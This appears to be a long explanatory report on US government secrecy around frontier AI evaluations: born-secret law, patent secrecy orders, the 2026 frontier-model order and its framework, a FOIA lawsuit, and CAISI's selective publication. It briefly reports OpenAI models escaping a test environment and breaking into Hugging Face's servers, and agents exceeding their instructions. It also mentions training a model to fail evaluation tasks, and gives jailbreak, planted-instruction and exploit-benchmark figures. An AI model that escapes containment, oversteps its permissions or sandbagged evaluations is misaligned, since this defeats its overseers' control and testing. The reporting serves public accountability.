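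Of the layers of a finding described earlier, the act plainly covers the product, but it is much less clear whether it covers the existence of the capability. Someone who reads "M can help design a nuclear weapon", or sees a score, does not learn how to design one. But the phrase "all data concerning" weapons design is broad, and the government could try to apply it to such a statement or score.

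Congress has not made information about cyber attacks or biological weapons "born secret", meaning classified from the moment it is created. The government can classify its own findings in those fields, but a private company's finding does not become classified just because it is dangerous.

### *United States v. Progressive*

According to Mark and Scher, only one court has ruled directly on whether born secrecy is compatible with free speech. The case began in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had worked out the design from public sources, interviews and visits. The government considered the article Restricted Data and asked a federal district court to block its publication.

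An order that forbids publication in advance is a *prior restraint*, and American courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified study of the Vietnam War. Judge Robert Warren nevertheless stopped *The Progressive* from publishing Morland's article. He reasoned that the Pentagon Papers were mostly history, while the article contained technical information that might help another country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. The Atomic Energy Act also expressly allowed the government to ask for an injunction, and no statute had done so for the Pentagon Papers. Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought that wrongly ruling for the magazine could lead to so many deaths that freedom of speech would become meaningless.

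The magazine appealed. Before the higher court could rule, a Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter with much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November 1979.

Warren's decision does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never considered born secrecy, so it remains undecided whether Congress can make a private person's conclusions secret when they rest on public sources. Frontier models make this question more pressing because they learn from enormous amounts of public text and can combine scattered facts, roughly as Morland did by hand. A company could create Restricted Data this way unintentionally and without anyone noticing.

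### Would a nuclear-style law work for AI?

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) examines whether the United States could license AI models and classify AI research. Its publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described it as a starting point on a subject outside its team's expertise. In a more detailed comparison with nuclear research, Mark and Scher argue that some AI research could become as dangerous as research on weapons of mass destruction. They say the Atomic Energy Act shows how Congress can keep private research secret, and that a similar law could let agencies classify AI research wherever it takes place.

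Mark and Scher find no existing law that authorises agencies to classify private AI research, so they do not think agencies can do this already. Under the *major questions doctrine*, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency makes a decision of great economic or political importance.

The nuclear regime is a precedent for what Congress can attempt. It has applied to private and academic work for about eighty years, and no court has struck it down. It is weaker evidence that secrecy works. Mark and Scher point out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in combat since 1945 and that there are no widely publicised reports of a terrorist group possessing one, though they concede that the role of secrecy may be indirect. American secrecy did not stop eight other countries from acquiring these weapons. Terrorists also lacked plutonium and enriched uranium, which are difficult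 to make and much easier to guard than ideas. Mark and Scher note that the physical barriers are lower for AI and conclude that a robust secrecy scheme is all the more necessary. Such a scheme would also have to succeed without the scarce materials that helped in the nuclear case.

The law's scope would also be harder to define than that of Restricted Data, which concerns one type of weapon and a few materials. A better training algorithm might improve a translation program, a medical assistant and a hacking agent at once. Congress would probably miss the next dangerous technique if it defined the category narrowly, but a broad definition could make much of computer science secret.

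The breadth matters because of the First Amendment, which Mark and Scher regard as the largest obstacle to classifying research. They expect a court to ask whether publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. That phrase comes from Justice Potter Stewart's separate opinion in the Pentagon Papers case, so courts have more freedom to depart from it than Mark and Scher suggest, but the test is still demanding. In September 2025, Mark and Scher wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. The incidents of 2026 would give the government more evidence to show a judge, but officials rated the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal as low in impact, and it did far less harm than a hydrogen bomb could.

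Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write, read and discuss, but not weights, which only give instructions to a machine. By the same reasoning, a report on what a model can do should have stronger protection than either, because people write it for other people to read. They also expect courts to accept a licensing scheme for model releases more readily than a ban on publishing research, if the scheme has clear standards, quick decisions and review by a judge. The government might therefore find it legally easier to hold back a model than to suppress a report about it. This is hypothetical for now, because the June 2026 order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

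Even a valid law would be hard to enforce. The Pentagon Papers were classified when the *New York Times* obtained them, and the government still had to go to court to try to stop publication. The sanctions in the Obama administration's order, such as dismissal or loss of access, apply to federal employees, contractors, licensees and grantees. To act against anyone else, the government needs a criminal statute or an injunction.

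Prosecutors often hesitate to bring leak cases because a public trial can reveal more secrets than the leak did. Agencies therefore handle many leaks through internal discipline. Mark and Scher report that prosecutions over Restricted Data are particularly rare. Even when the government arrested Ben-Ami Kadish in 2008 over roughly 150 documents, some containing Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, it brought espionage charges rather than charges under the Atomic Energy Act.

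An injunction against one publisher cannot keep material secret once another publisher has it, as the *Press Connection* showed by printing a single letter. AI researchers can post their work online within minutes. In the Discord leak of 2023, Jack Teixeira shared top secret assessments of the war in Ukraine in chat rooms, despite having worked under a system of clearances and controlled access. He later pleaded guilty. Most AI researchers have never worked under such a system, and many live outside the United States.

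### Patent secrecy orders

The government has a more limited power over private inventions. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows potentially sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the patent office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent, even if the inventor has never received government money. An order normally lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. The inventor can seek compensation. An inventor who discloses the invention anyway can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years.

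These orders have little direct effect on capability findings because a test score is not an invention. They could apply to a method the developer used, such as a new technique for finding software flaws automatically, but only if the developer applied for a patent. The act will rarely affect a company that prefers to keep its techniques as trade secrets.

However, the patent system provides some of the best evidence on the drawbacks of compulsory secrecy. During the Second World War, the patent office issued secrecy orders for about 11,000 applications, many of them involving radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended, which allowed the economist Daniel Gross to study what had happened to the inventions. He published the results in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023).

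Gross compared inventions under secrecy orders with similar inventions that remained open, and he followed the companies that had received orders. Secrecy seems to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, but other inventors built less on the secret inventions, and companies had more difficulty turning them into products. Companies also shifted their patenting away from the fields in which they had received orders, and continued to do so until at least 1960, long after the orders had ended.

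The comparison is imperfect because officials did not choose at random which inventions to keep secret. If they picked the most important ones, other inventors would normally have built on them more than on the open inventions, so secrecy did more harm than the comparison shows. It did less harm than the comparison shows if they picked specialised military devices with few civilian uses. Patents also leave out progress that nobody tried to patent.

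For AI, the study is most relevant to techniques. If the government made developers keep a new training method secret, other researchers would probably build on it less, and the developers might turn to work that officials were less likely to restrict. The study applies less to capability findings, which describe what a model can do but not how to build it. Rivals can still learn from these findings. If they hear that a model has found flaws in hospital software, they know the problem is solvable.

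## Confidentiality outside the classification system

Officials can keep such news from rivals, or from everyone else, without classifying it. It can stay *confidential but unclassified* under a contract or a statute, or because officials choose not to publish it. A nondisclosure agreement binds the people who sign it, and they usually risk a lawsuit or the loss of access if they break it. Statutes can go further. The Trade Secrets Act, for example, makes it a crime for a federal employee to reveal a company's trade secrets without legal authority. An official's decision not to publish binds nobody else, and the next official can reverse it.

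This kind of confidentiality is weaker than classification but has fewer limits. An official who keeps a document unpublished does not have to describe any damage from disclosure, mark the secret portions or set an end date. If somebody requests the document under FOIA, however, the agency must release it unless one of the act's nine exemptions applies. The best-documented example in AI is the US government's framework for testing frontier models, which officials finished in the summer of 2026 and have refused to release.

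### The June order

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 classified only a small part of the testing system. The order, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until August 1, to create a benchmark and a framework. The benchmark is a standard test of a model's cyber capabilities, and the order classifies the whole benchmarking process, including the threshold for covered frontier models. Before deciding that a model is covered, the NSA's director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of the federal cybersecurity agency and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials.

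The *framework* is the set of terms on which developers take part, and the order does not call it classified. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days and help them select the trusted partners. A rejected draft from May would have allowed 90 days, while some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

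The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the government gets a model more than 30 days before the public does. OpenAI began previewing GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in late June and released it generally on July 9 (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). If officials had a model for the full 30 days before a preview of that length, they would have it about six weeks before ordinary customers.

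The government's access is also subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These terms are most naturally read as restraints on officials, because a developer that hands over its most valuable product wants a promise that nobody will copy it or show it to a competitor. But the wording could also bind the developer, for example to a promise not to reveal what the NSA's testers found, and that might keep a capability finding from the public. Only the framework's text would show which promises it contains.

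The clause that rules out mandatory licensing under the order also rules out any "preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so the order leaves a developer free to decline to take part and to release its model whenever it likes. However, the clause limits only the order's section on frontier models, not the government's other powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with the export-control directive that took Mythos and Fable offline worldwide, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not rely on it to contest the NSA's decision about a model.

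### What developers may not learn

The order lets officials tell a developer only that its model is covered, as they did with M, and withhold the detailed results. There are good reasons for this, since a company that knew the tasks could train M to fail them, and each additional person who knew them would make a leak to a foreign intelligence service more likely. But the developer can't predict whether its next model will be covered, which makes it hard to plan a release date, and it can't design safeguards for the particular skills that worried the testers.

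Developers were unsure about unclassified matters too. On September 9, more than five weeks after the deadline, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that, according to its sources, several basic questions remained unanswered, including how to engage the government, who would review the models and how to define a covered frontier model. One person's paraphrase of the government's definition ended with "you know what I mean". A White House official replied that the White House was still working with industry to carry out the framework.

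### GOLD EAGLE

The order also required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days, with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure taking part voluntarily. The White House announced the clearinghouse on July 14 under the name GOLD EAGLE.

Such a body could help with the flaw that M found in the hospitals' file-transfer program. The developer would report the flaw to the clearinghouse, whose staff would confirm that it was real and check whether anyone else was already working on it. They would then judge how urgent it was compared with other flaws and help the program's maker distribute a repair. Everyone involved has a strong reason to keep the details secret until hospitals have installed the repair.

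That reason does not apply to the programme's rules, because disclosing the terms of participation and the legal authority for the clearinghouse would not help anyone break into a hospital's systems. The White House explained neither and did not name any participating company, according to Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that later sued over the secrecy.

GOLD EAGLE seems to depend on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats and keeps what they share with the government out of public records. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed with its lawsuit, these protections lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025, and Congress then extended them twice, most recently to September 30, 2026. In August the Senate passed a further extension to December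 11, but the House's version of the bill did not include one. A senior official said at the launch that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without the act. Congress therefore had to decide whether to renew the act partly to support a programme whose terms, according to Protect Democracy, it had not seen.

### A finished framework that stayed private

On August 3 a White House official told reporters that the framework was complete by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official would not describe the contents and said the White House would not "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified.

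White House staff went over the framework with companies the next day. The White House did not plan to publish it and would give the details only to participating companies, according to three unnamed sources in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). That left other developers, researchers and allied governments to guess what it contained. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

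Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes mostly from people who spoke anonymously to Axios after the White House briefed them. Protect Democracy's memorandum collects their descriptions. The framework reportedly covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, and does not clearly define "state of the art". This scope is narrower than that of the order, which does not exclude open models, but perhaps also broader in that the order's benchmark concerns only cyber capabilities.

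During the 30 days, the developer reportedly has to keep the model in a high-security environment, log access to it and restrict its employees' use of it. The order does not mention restrictions on employees. If the description is accurate, the framework limits how many people learn what the model can do, inside the company as well as outside. That makes theft less likely, but it also leaves fewer employees able to notice if the company's system card omits something important.

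### From request to refusal

On August 7 Protect Democracy sent a FOIA request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control office. *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) asked for the text of the framework, the terms of GOLD EAGLE and, for each, the companies involved and the legal authority. The organisation later stressed that it did not want classified information, including the benchmark and the thresholds. It did not send the request to the NSA, whose director decides which models are covered.

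Protect Democracy asked the agencies to hurry. It argued that each new model was being reviewed under rules nobody could examine, so the records would lose much of their value within weeks. On August 17 the cyber director's office answered that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources to find and review the records. By September 1 none of the four agencies had released anything, and Protect Democracy sued them in the federal district court in Washington. It asked the judge to order a complete search by September 15 and the release of all non-exempt records by September 30.

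The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a joint report to the court on September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, any GOLD EAGLE terms that officials had given to AI companies, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority. It dropped its request for records identifying the participating developers.

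On October 30 the cyber director's office replied for all four agencies that it was withholding everything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the letter and its *Vaughn index*, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the reason for withholding it. The agencies had found 30 records with a total of 60 pages:

| Record | Pages | Date (2026) | Exemptions claimed |
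|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Even a refusal of this kind reveals some information. The public now knows the framework's title, date and length, which is short for a document that covers confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property and the choice of partners. The dates of the messages also show that officials were clearing trusted partners by June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework, so they began choosing partners before they had finished the rules. This is consistent with a memo from the same period, reported by The Information, in which Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government would approve access to GPT-5.6 "customer by customer".

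The index contains no GOLD EAGLE terms. Officials may never have given the companies written terms, or the terms may be in the files of an agency that Protect Democracy did not sue, such as the Department of Homeland Security, which helped launch the programme.

Officials pointed to the draft order from May for the legal authority. The draft includes discussion between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose lawyers advise the executive branch. An unsigned draft can't authorise anything, and the signed order cites only the president's authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States", without naming a statute for the framework. If the search was thorough, these four agencies have no other document that sets out the legal basis, which supports Protect Democracy's complaint that the government never identified a legal basis.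 However, a voluntary programme may not need much of one.

### The four exemptions

*Exemption 1* covers information that officials have properly classified under an executive order. Under the test in a case before the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, the information must meet the criteria of the 2009 classification order and someone must actually have classified it, even if disclosure would be dangerous. According to the October letter, disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". This phrase matches none of the three classification levels, because Secret requires "serious" damage and Top Secret "exceptionally grave" damage, so it doesn't show at what level anyone classified the records.

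The government can use Exemption 3 to withhold information that another statute specifically protects. The information need not be classified, although officials often also claim Exemption 1, which covers classified information, for the same record. The Department of Justice's *Project Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI* (2025) describes a case in which intelligence officials combined Exemption 1 with a law that protects intelligence sources and methods. Claiming both exemptions is a sensible precaution, since a judge who rejects one may accept the other.

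Officials relied on the 2015 information-sharing act to withhold the framework and the partner messages. The act protects *cyber threat indicators*, such as the details of an attack or a software flaw, and defensive measures that companies share with the government. M's hospital flaw would clearly qualify. It is much less clear that a framework written by officials or a customer's name would. A passage describing a company's defensive measure might qualify, but that would not justify withholding all seven pages. The act's uncertain future makes little difference here, because information that companies shared before a lapse stays protected.

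Exemption 4 applies to trade secrets and to confidential commercial information that the government has obtained from an outside party. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Officials claimed this exemption because they had identified the trusted partners from confidential customer lists.

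Suppose a developer submits a list of 200 customers and officials clear 40 of them. The exemption probably covers the 40 names, because they came from the developer and would be valuable to its competitors. But the government made the decision to clear 40 and turn down 160. If the messages give the number of partners or the reasons for choosing them, officials could black out the names and release the rest.

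Exemption 5 protects internal documents that would be privileged in a lawsuit. Officials claimed three privileges, which cover communications with the president and his close advisers, deliberations before a decision, and legal advice. The draft order from May fits all three well. People would give less candid advice if every abandoned draft became public.

The claim looks weaker for the framework. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that agencies can't use this exemption to withhold the rules they actually apply. According to the White House, the framework was complete by August 1. Officials had also gone over it with companies, which makes it harder to call the document internal.

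The presidential communications privilege is the government's best argument, because it can cover final documents as well as drafts. The Department of Homeland Security claimed this privilege when it withheld an entire report on the screening of people entering the country, which a 2017 executive order had required, according to a court document in Justia's *Council on American-Islamic Relations*. But the privilege fits a report to the president more naturally than a set of terms for AI companies.

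### Unclassified in August, classified in October?

The Next Web reported in August that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. The White House official's remark on August 3 implied the same. Less than three months later, officials claimed that the framework fell under an exemption that applies only to classified information.

The two positions may be compatible. The official may have spoken imprecisely, and although the June order described only the benchmarking process as classified, it did not prohibit classifying the framework too. Or the framework might contain a few classified details, such as the threshold, among unclassified rules. But agencies must release whatever they can reasonably separate from the exempt material, and officials claimed they could not separate anything in the seven pages.

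Officials could also have classified the framework after August 3. The 2009 order allows this even after a FOIA request, provided the information has not been officially published. The agency's head, deputy head or senior classification official must then take part in the decision or direct it, and must consider each document individually. This would be lawful if the framework met the usual conditions, but it would look as if the request had prompted the secrecy. A classified document normally lists the date of the decision and who made it, so the government could easily show whether this happened.

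Exemption 1 is harder to reconcile with the companies' access to the records, because people without clearances may not see classified information. Officials discussed the framework with companies in August, and the 28 partner records are emails to AI companies, except for one letter. Large developers employ people with clearances, and the government has secure networks for classified messages, so officials may have followed the rules. But if they used ordinary email or briefed people without clearances, either the information was not classified at the time or they mishandled it.

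The security argument is stronger for the partner messages than for the framework. A message that clears a hospital to use a covered model reveals that the NSA has designated that model, and outsiders could use such designations to estimate the classified threshold. If they knew that M was covered and had a public score of 26 out of 40, and that a similar model that scored 21 was not covered, they could guess that the threshold lay roughly between those scores. That risk would justify withholding the names of the models, but not the general rules for testing them.

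### Reasons and objections

The White House argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that tests related to national security could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. That is a good reason to withhold the test tasks, but Protect Democracy did not request them. There is also a reasonable case for withholding the partners' names. An attacker who knew them could break into a partner, such as a water company, to use its early access to a powerful hacking model, or look for easier targets among companies that were not partners.

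Neither argument explains why the public can't read the rules for choosing partners. Protect Democracy argues that without these rules, Congress can't supervise the programme, companies can't find out why officials excluded them, and nobody can check for favouritism. Allen (2026) makes the same case on the organisation's behalf in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, and adds that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before. He also claims that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. That overstates the framework's formal power, since taking part is voluntary, but the suspension of Anthropic's models makes the concern understandable.

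Lawmakers have objected too. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, accused Trump of "completely failing to keep us safe from the dangers of AI". California state senator Josh Becker gave the court a declaration supporting Protect Democracy. In its memorandum, Protect Democracy notes that a state legislature faced votes on AI standards without having seen the federal framework. If the legislators had known what the framework required, they could have avoided duplicating or contradicting it.

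The secrecy also makes it harder to judge the quality of the tests. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation often critical of the AI industry, objected in the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that the public can't examine whether the benchmarks are any good or even relevant. Publishing the framework would only partly address her objection, because the benchmarks would remain classified.

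Protect Democracy's complaint gives a more specific example from July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About six weeks later, on August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations it had invited to investigate, published their own analysis. Researchers who wanted to prevent a repeat could study those reports, but they could not find out whether the government's review checked for the same kind of failure, and the government had not released even the rules of its tests. The comparison is a little generous to OpenAI, which could choose its investigators and what to publish.

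By November 6, a week after the refusal, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions. U.S. courts review such refusals afresh, interpret the exemptions narrowly and require the agency to justify withholding. But in practice, judges give considerable weight to officials' sworn statements about national security, which makes Exemption 1 difficult to overcome if the records really are classified. A judge who doubts the government's account can read the seven pages in private and order officials to release any part that no exemption covers.

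## Which evaluation findings governments choose to publish

Most government test results reach the public only if an agency decides to post them, although a judge can order officials to release a document that somebody has requested. *Selective publication* means releasing some findings and holding back others. The resulting public record can mislead even if every report in it is accurate. Suppose a testing centre finds a dangerous skill in 4 of 10 domestic models and 1 of 4 foreign ones. If it publishes only the foreign results, readers will think that 25% of models have the skill, when the true share is about 36% (5 of 14). They will also learn nothing about the domestic models, which are probably the ones they use.

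Officials can select within a report too, by printing a score without the tasks, or the results on hacking without those on biology.

### Seven public evaluations

CAISI and its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, have published at least seven evaluations of named models:

| Date | Model | Developer | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Anthropic, US | Testers got past the safeguards in most cases |
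| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI, US | Solved three cryptography problems that no comparison model had solved |
| September 30, 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek, China | Behind US models in performance, cost, security and adoption |
| November 2025 (tested) | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI, China | Best Chinese model at its release, but behind the leading US models |
| May 1, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | About eight months behind the frontier |
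| July 17, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
| July 23, 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | Far behind the best US models at cyber attack |

The institute ran the two 2024 evaluations jointly with its British counterpart, testing American models before their release. All five evaluations since the institute became CAISI in June 2025 concern Chinese models.

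The first of the five, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, set the pattern for the others. In it, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted. When testers used a common jailbreak, that model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates".

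By May 5, 2026, when NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations, five of these seven were public, or at most one in eight of the total. The fraction may be much smaller, because NIST gave the total directly after describing what its agreements with developers allow, and may have counted only tests under those agreements. That count would exclude tests of Chinese open-weight models, which CAISI can download without an agreement. Only two of the 40 or more evaluations would then be public, both from 2024.

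Foreign models are almost certainly over-represented among the published evaluations. Three of the five evaluations public by early May concerned Chinese models. If those five were representative, about 24 of the 40 evaluations in NIST's total would concern Chinese models too. That is hard to believe, because NIST presented the total as the product of its agreements with American companies, and the total included evaluations of unreleased models.

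There are at least four possible reasons for this pattern, and the count alone can't show which of them apply. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate", so CAISI may have been following instructions. American developers hand over unreleased products voluntarily and could stop if CAISI embarrassed them, whereas Z.ai has no such leverage. Results for American models with their safeguards off may also be more sensitive, because American models are the strongest. And a report in which a rival comes second is politically welcome. The two evaluations from 2024 suggest that agreements with developers don't make publication impossible, although CAISI has since renegotiated those agreements.

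Selective publication predates this administration. In October 2024 about 40 researchers attacked several AI systems, including Meta's Llama, at an event in Virginia that another NIST programme helped to run. They found 139 new ways around the safeguards. NIST never published the report, and several people told Wired that it wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden as well. All these people spoke anonymously, and NIST declined to comment.

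### American results in reports on Chinese models

The table slightly understates what CAISI has published about American models, because CAISI also uses them as comparisons when it evaluates other models. The main example is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which includes scores for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI tested these models with outer safeguards such as filters switched off, but left their trained refusals in place. Customers cannot use the models in that condition, so the public could not have obtained these capability findings itself.

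One of the tests was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed. It gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and awards points for each stage of an attack, from crashing the program to making it run the attacker's code. Mythos Preview earned 57.2% of the points, GPT-5.5 40.7%, Opus 4.8 38.1% and GLM-5.2 21.4%.

Six days later, CAISI and its British partner, UK AISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench again and added "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the American models did so for an average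 of 20 of the 41 flaws.

This time the text does not name the American models. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives their average score as 76.2%, against 32.2% for Kimi K3. Since Mythos Preview had scored only 57.2% in the earlier report, the unnamed group probably includes stronger models. Any change in the test set-up is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because GLM-5.2's score rose only from 21.4% to 24% between the two reports. Readers therefore learned that some American models were much better at writing attack code than any CAISI had scored by name, but could not tell whose they were. The average also does not show the best score, since two models that scored 60% and 92% would have the same average as two that both scored 76%.

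The reports on Chinese models also have gaps. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The GLM-5.2 assessment has sections on general ability, cyber attack, agent security and safeguards, but none on propaganda or censorship. CAISI may have skipped those tests or withheld the results.

CAISI also withholds tasks for ordinary scientific reasons. ExploitBench is public, but PortBench, which has models translate software between programming languages, is not. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on its own software test, which no model could have seen in training, although Z.ai had ranked GLM-5.2 between two later Opus models in coding.

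### The reported halt of June 2026

On June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed the order on frontier models, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. The article, which also appeared in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cited people familiar with the matter, who said that Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, was among those officials. CAISI kept testing models internally.

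The only reason these sources attributed to the officials was implementing the order. Some people in the administration believed instead that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluations. Others were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. All of these sources were anonymous, and several may have been on the losing side of that dispute. Speaking on the record, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston praised Cairncross and said the administration was "working closely together", without confirming or denying the halt.

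CAISI's notice of its May testing agreements later disappeared from its website. The Journal's unnamed sources said White House officials had ordered the removal while they completed the executive order. Transformer attributed the removal to the Commerce Department, which it said gave no explanation. Both accounts could be true, since CAISI is part of that department.

Members of Congress soon asked about the halt. On June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science director, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd supported the administration's security aims, and one of his main arguments was that CAISI had shown the public how Chinese models compared with American ones. He did not ask specifically for results on American models.

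In August, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked the White House how it assessed frontier models and what its policy was on limiting access to them, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026). Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, sent Lutnick four questions on August 13 and requested answers by September 1. He asked why the reports were blocked, why the announcement was removed and why two CAISI directors had left. But his main complaint was that CAISI no longer published findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship. Both Budd and Khanna thus defended the type of report that CAISI was already most likely to publish.

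### What CAISI published after the halt

The assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both appeared in July, more than five weeks after the Journal's article. The GLM-5.2 document is dated July 8 but gives Z.ai's market value as of July 17, the day the document was released, so editing continued until release. In October the centre, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency jointly issued ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. One practice is to share the details of such incidents with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

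The centre has published no evaluation of an American model since 2024, apart from scores in its reports on Chinese models, and evaluations of any kind seem to have become rare after July 2026. The Associated Press overstated this when it reported in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". In late November the centre's page still displayed the GLM-5.2 assessment under its news.

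The July reports are also hard to reconcile with the halt as the Journal described it. If CAISI had to remain silent until the government implemented the order, it should have published nothing before August, when officials finished the framework. Perhaps the halt ended early, officials approved exceptions, or the halt never applied to Chinese models. The last explanation would fit the record best, but nobody has published the instruction, and it may have been given only orally.

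CAISI had published only reports on Chinese models for a year before June 2026, so the halt can't explain that focus, whatever the halt's terms. Officials may have stopped the centre from publishing results on American models, but there is no public evidence that it planned to publish any.

### Informal reports to the White House

In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre, by then called CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office that the article did not identify. It cited two former government officials who knew of the conversations and wanted to protect current staff from reprisals. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

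Critics told the news agency that White House officials might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The article gives no example of a changed finding. The centre already had reason to heed the White House, which had removed one of its directors in April after four days in the job. His successor resigned in July, and the head of NIST has since run the centre on an acting basis.

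An informal arrangement matters mainly because it is hard to trace. If a deputy secretary signs an order to delay a report, Congress can ask her why, and a FOIA request can uncover the order. But a White House aide who says by phone that the timing is bad may leave no record. Staff may later choose not to propose a report they expect to be rejected, in which case selective publication would continue without an explicit prohibition.

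### The British record

UK AISI publishes results on named American models. It tested GPT-5.5 on *capture-the-flag* problems, in which the model must break into a program to retrieve hidden text. On the hardest set, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Today. GPT-5.5 finished one task in 10 minutes and 22 seconds that would take a human expert about 12 hours. It also completed a simulation called "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts. No model completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial control system.

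The failures in "Cooling Tower" are as useful to the public as the successes because they suggest, but don't prove, that attacking a power plant was still harder for these models than attacking an office network.

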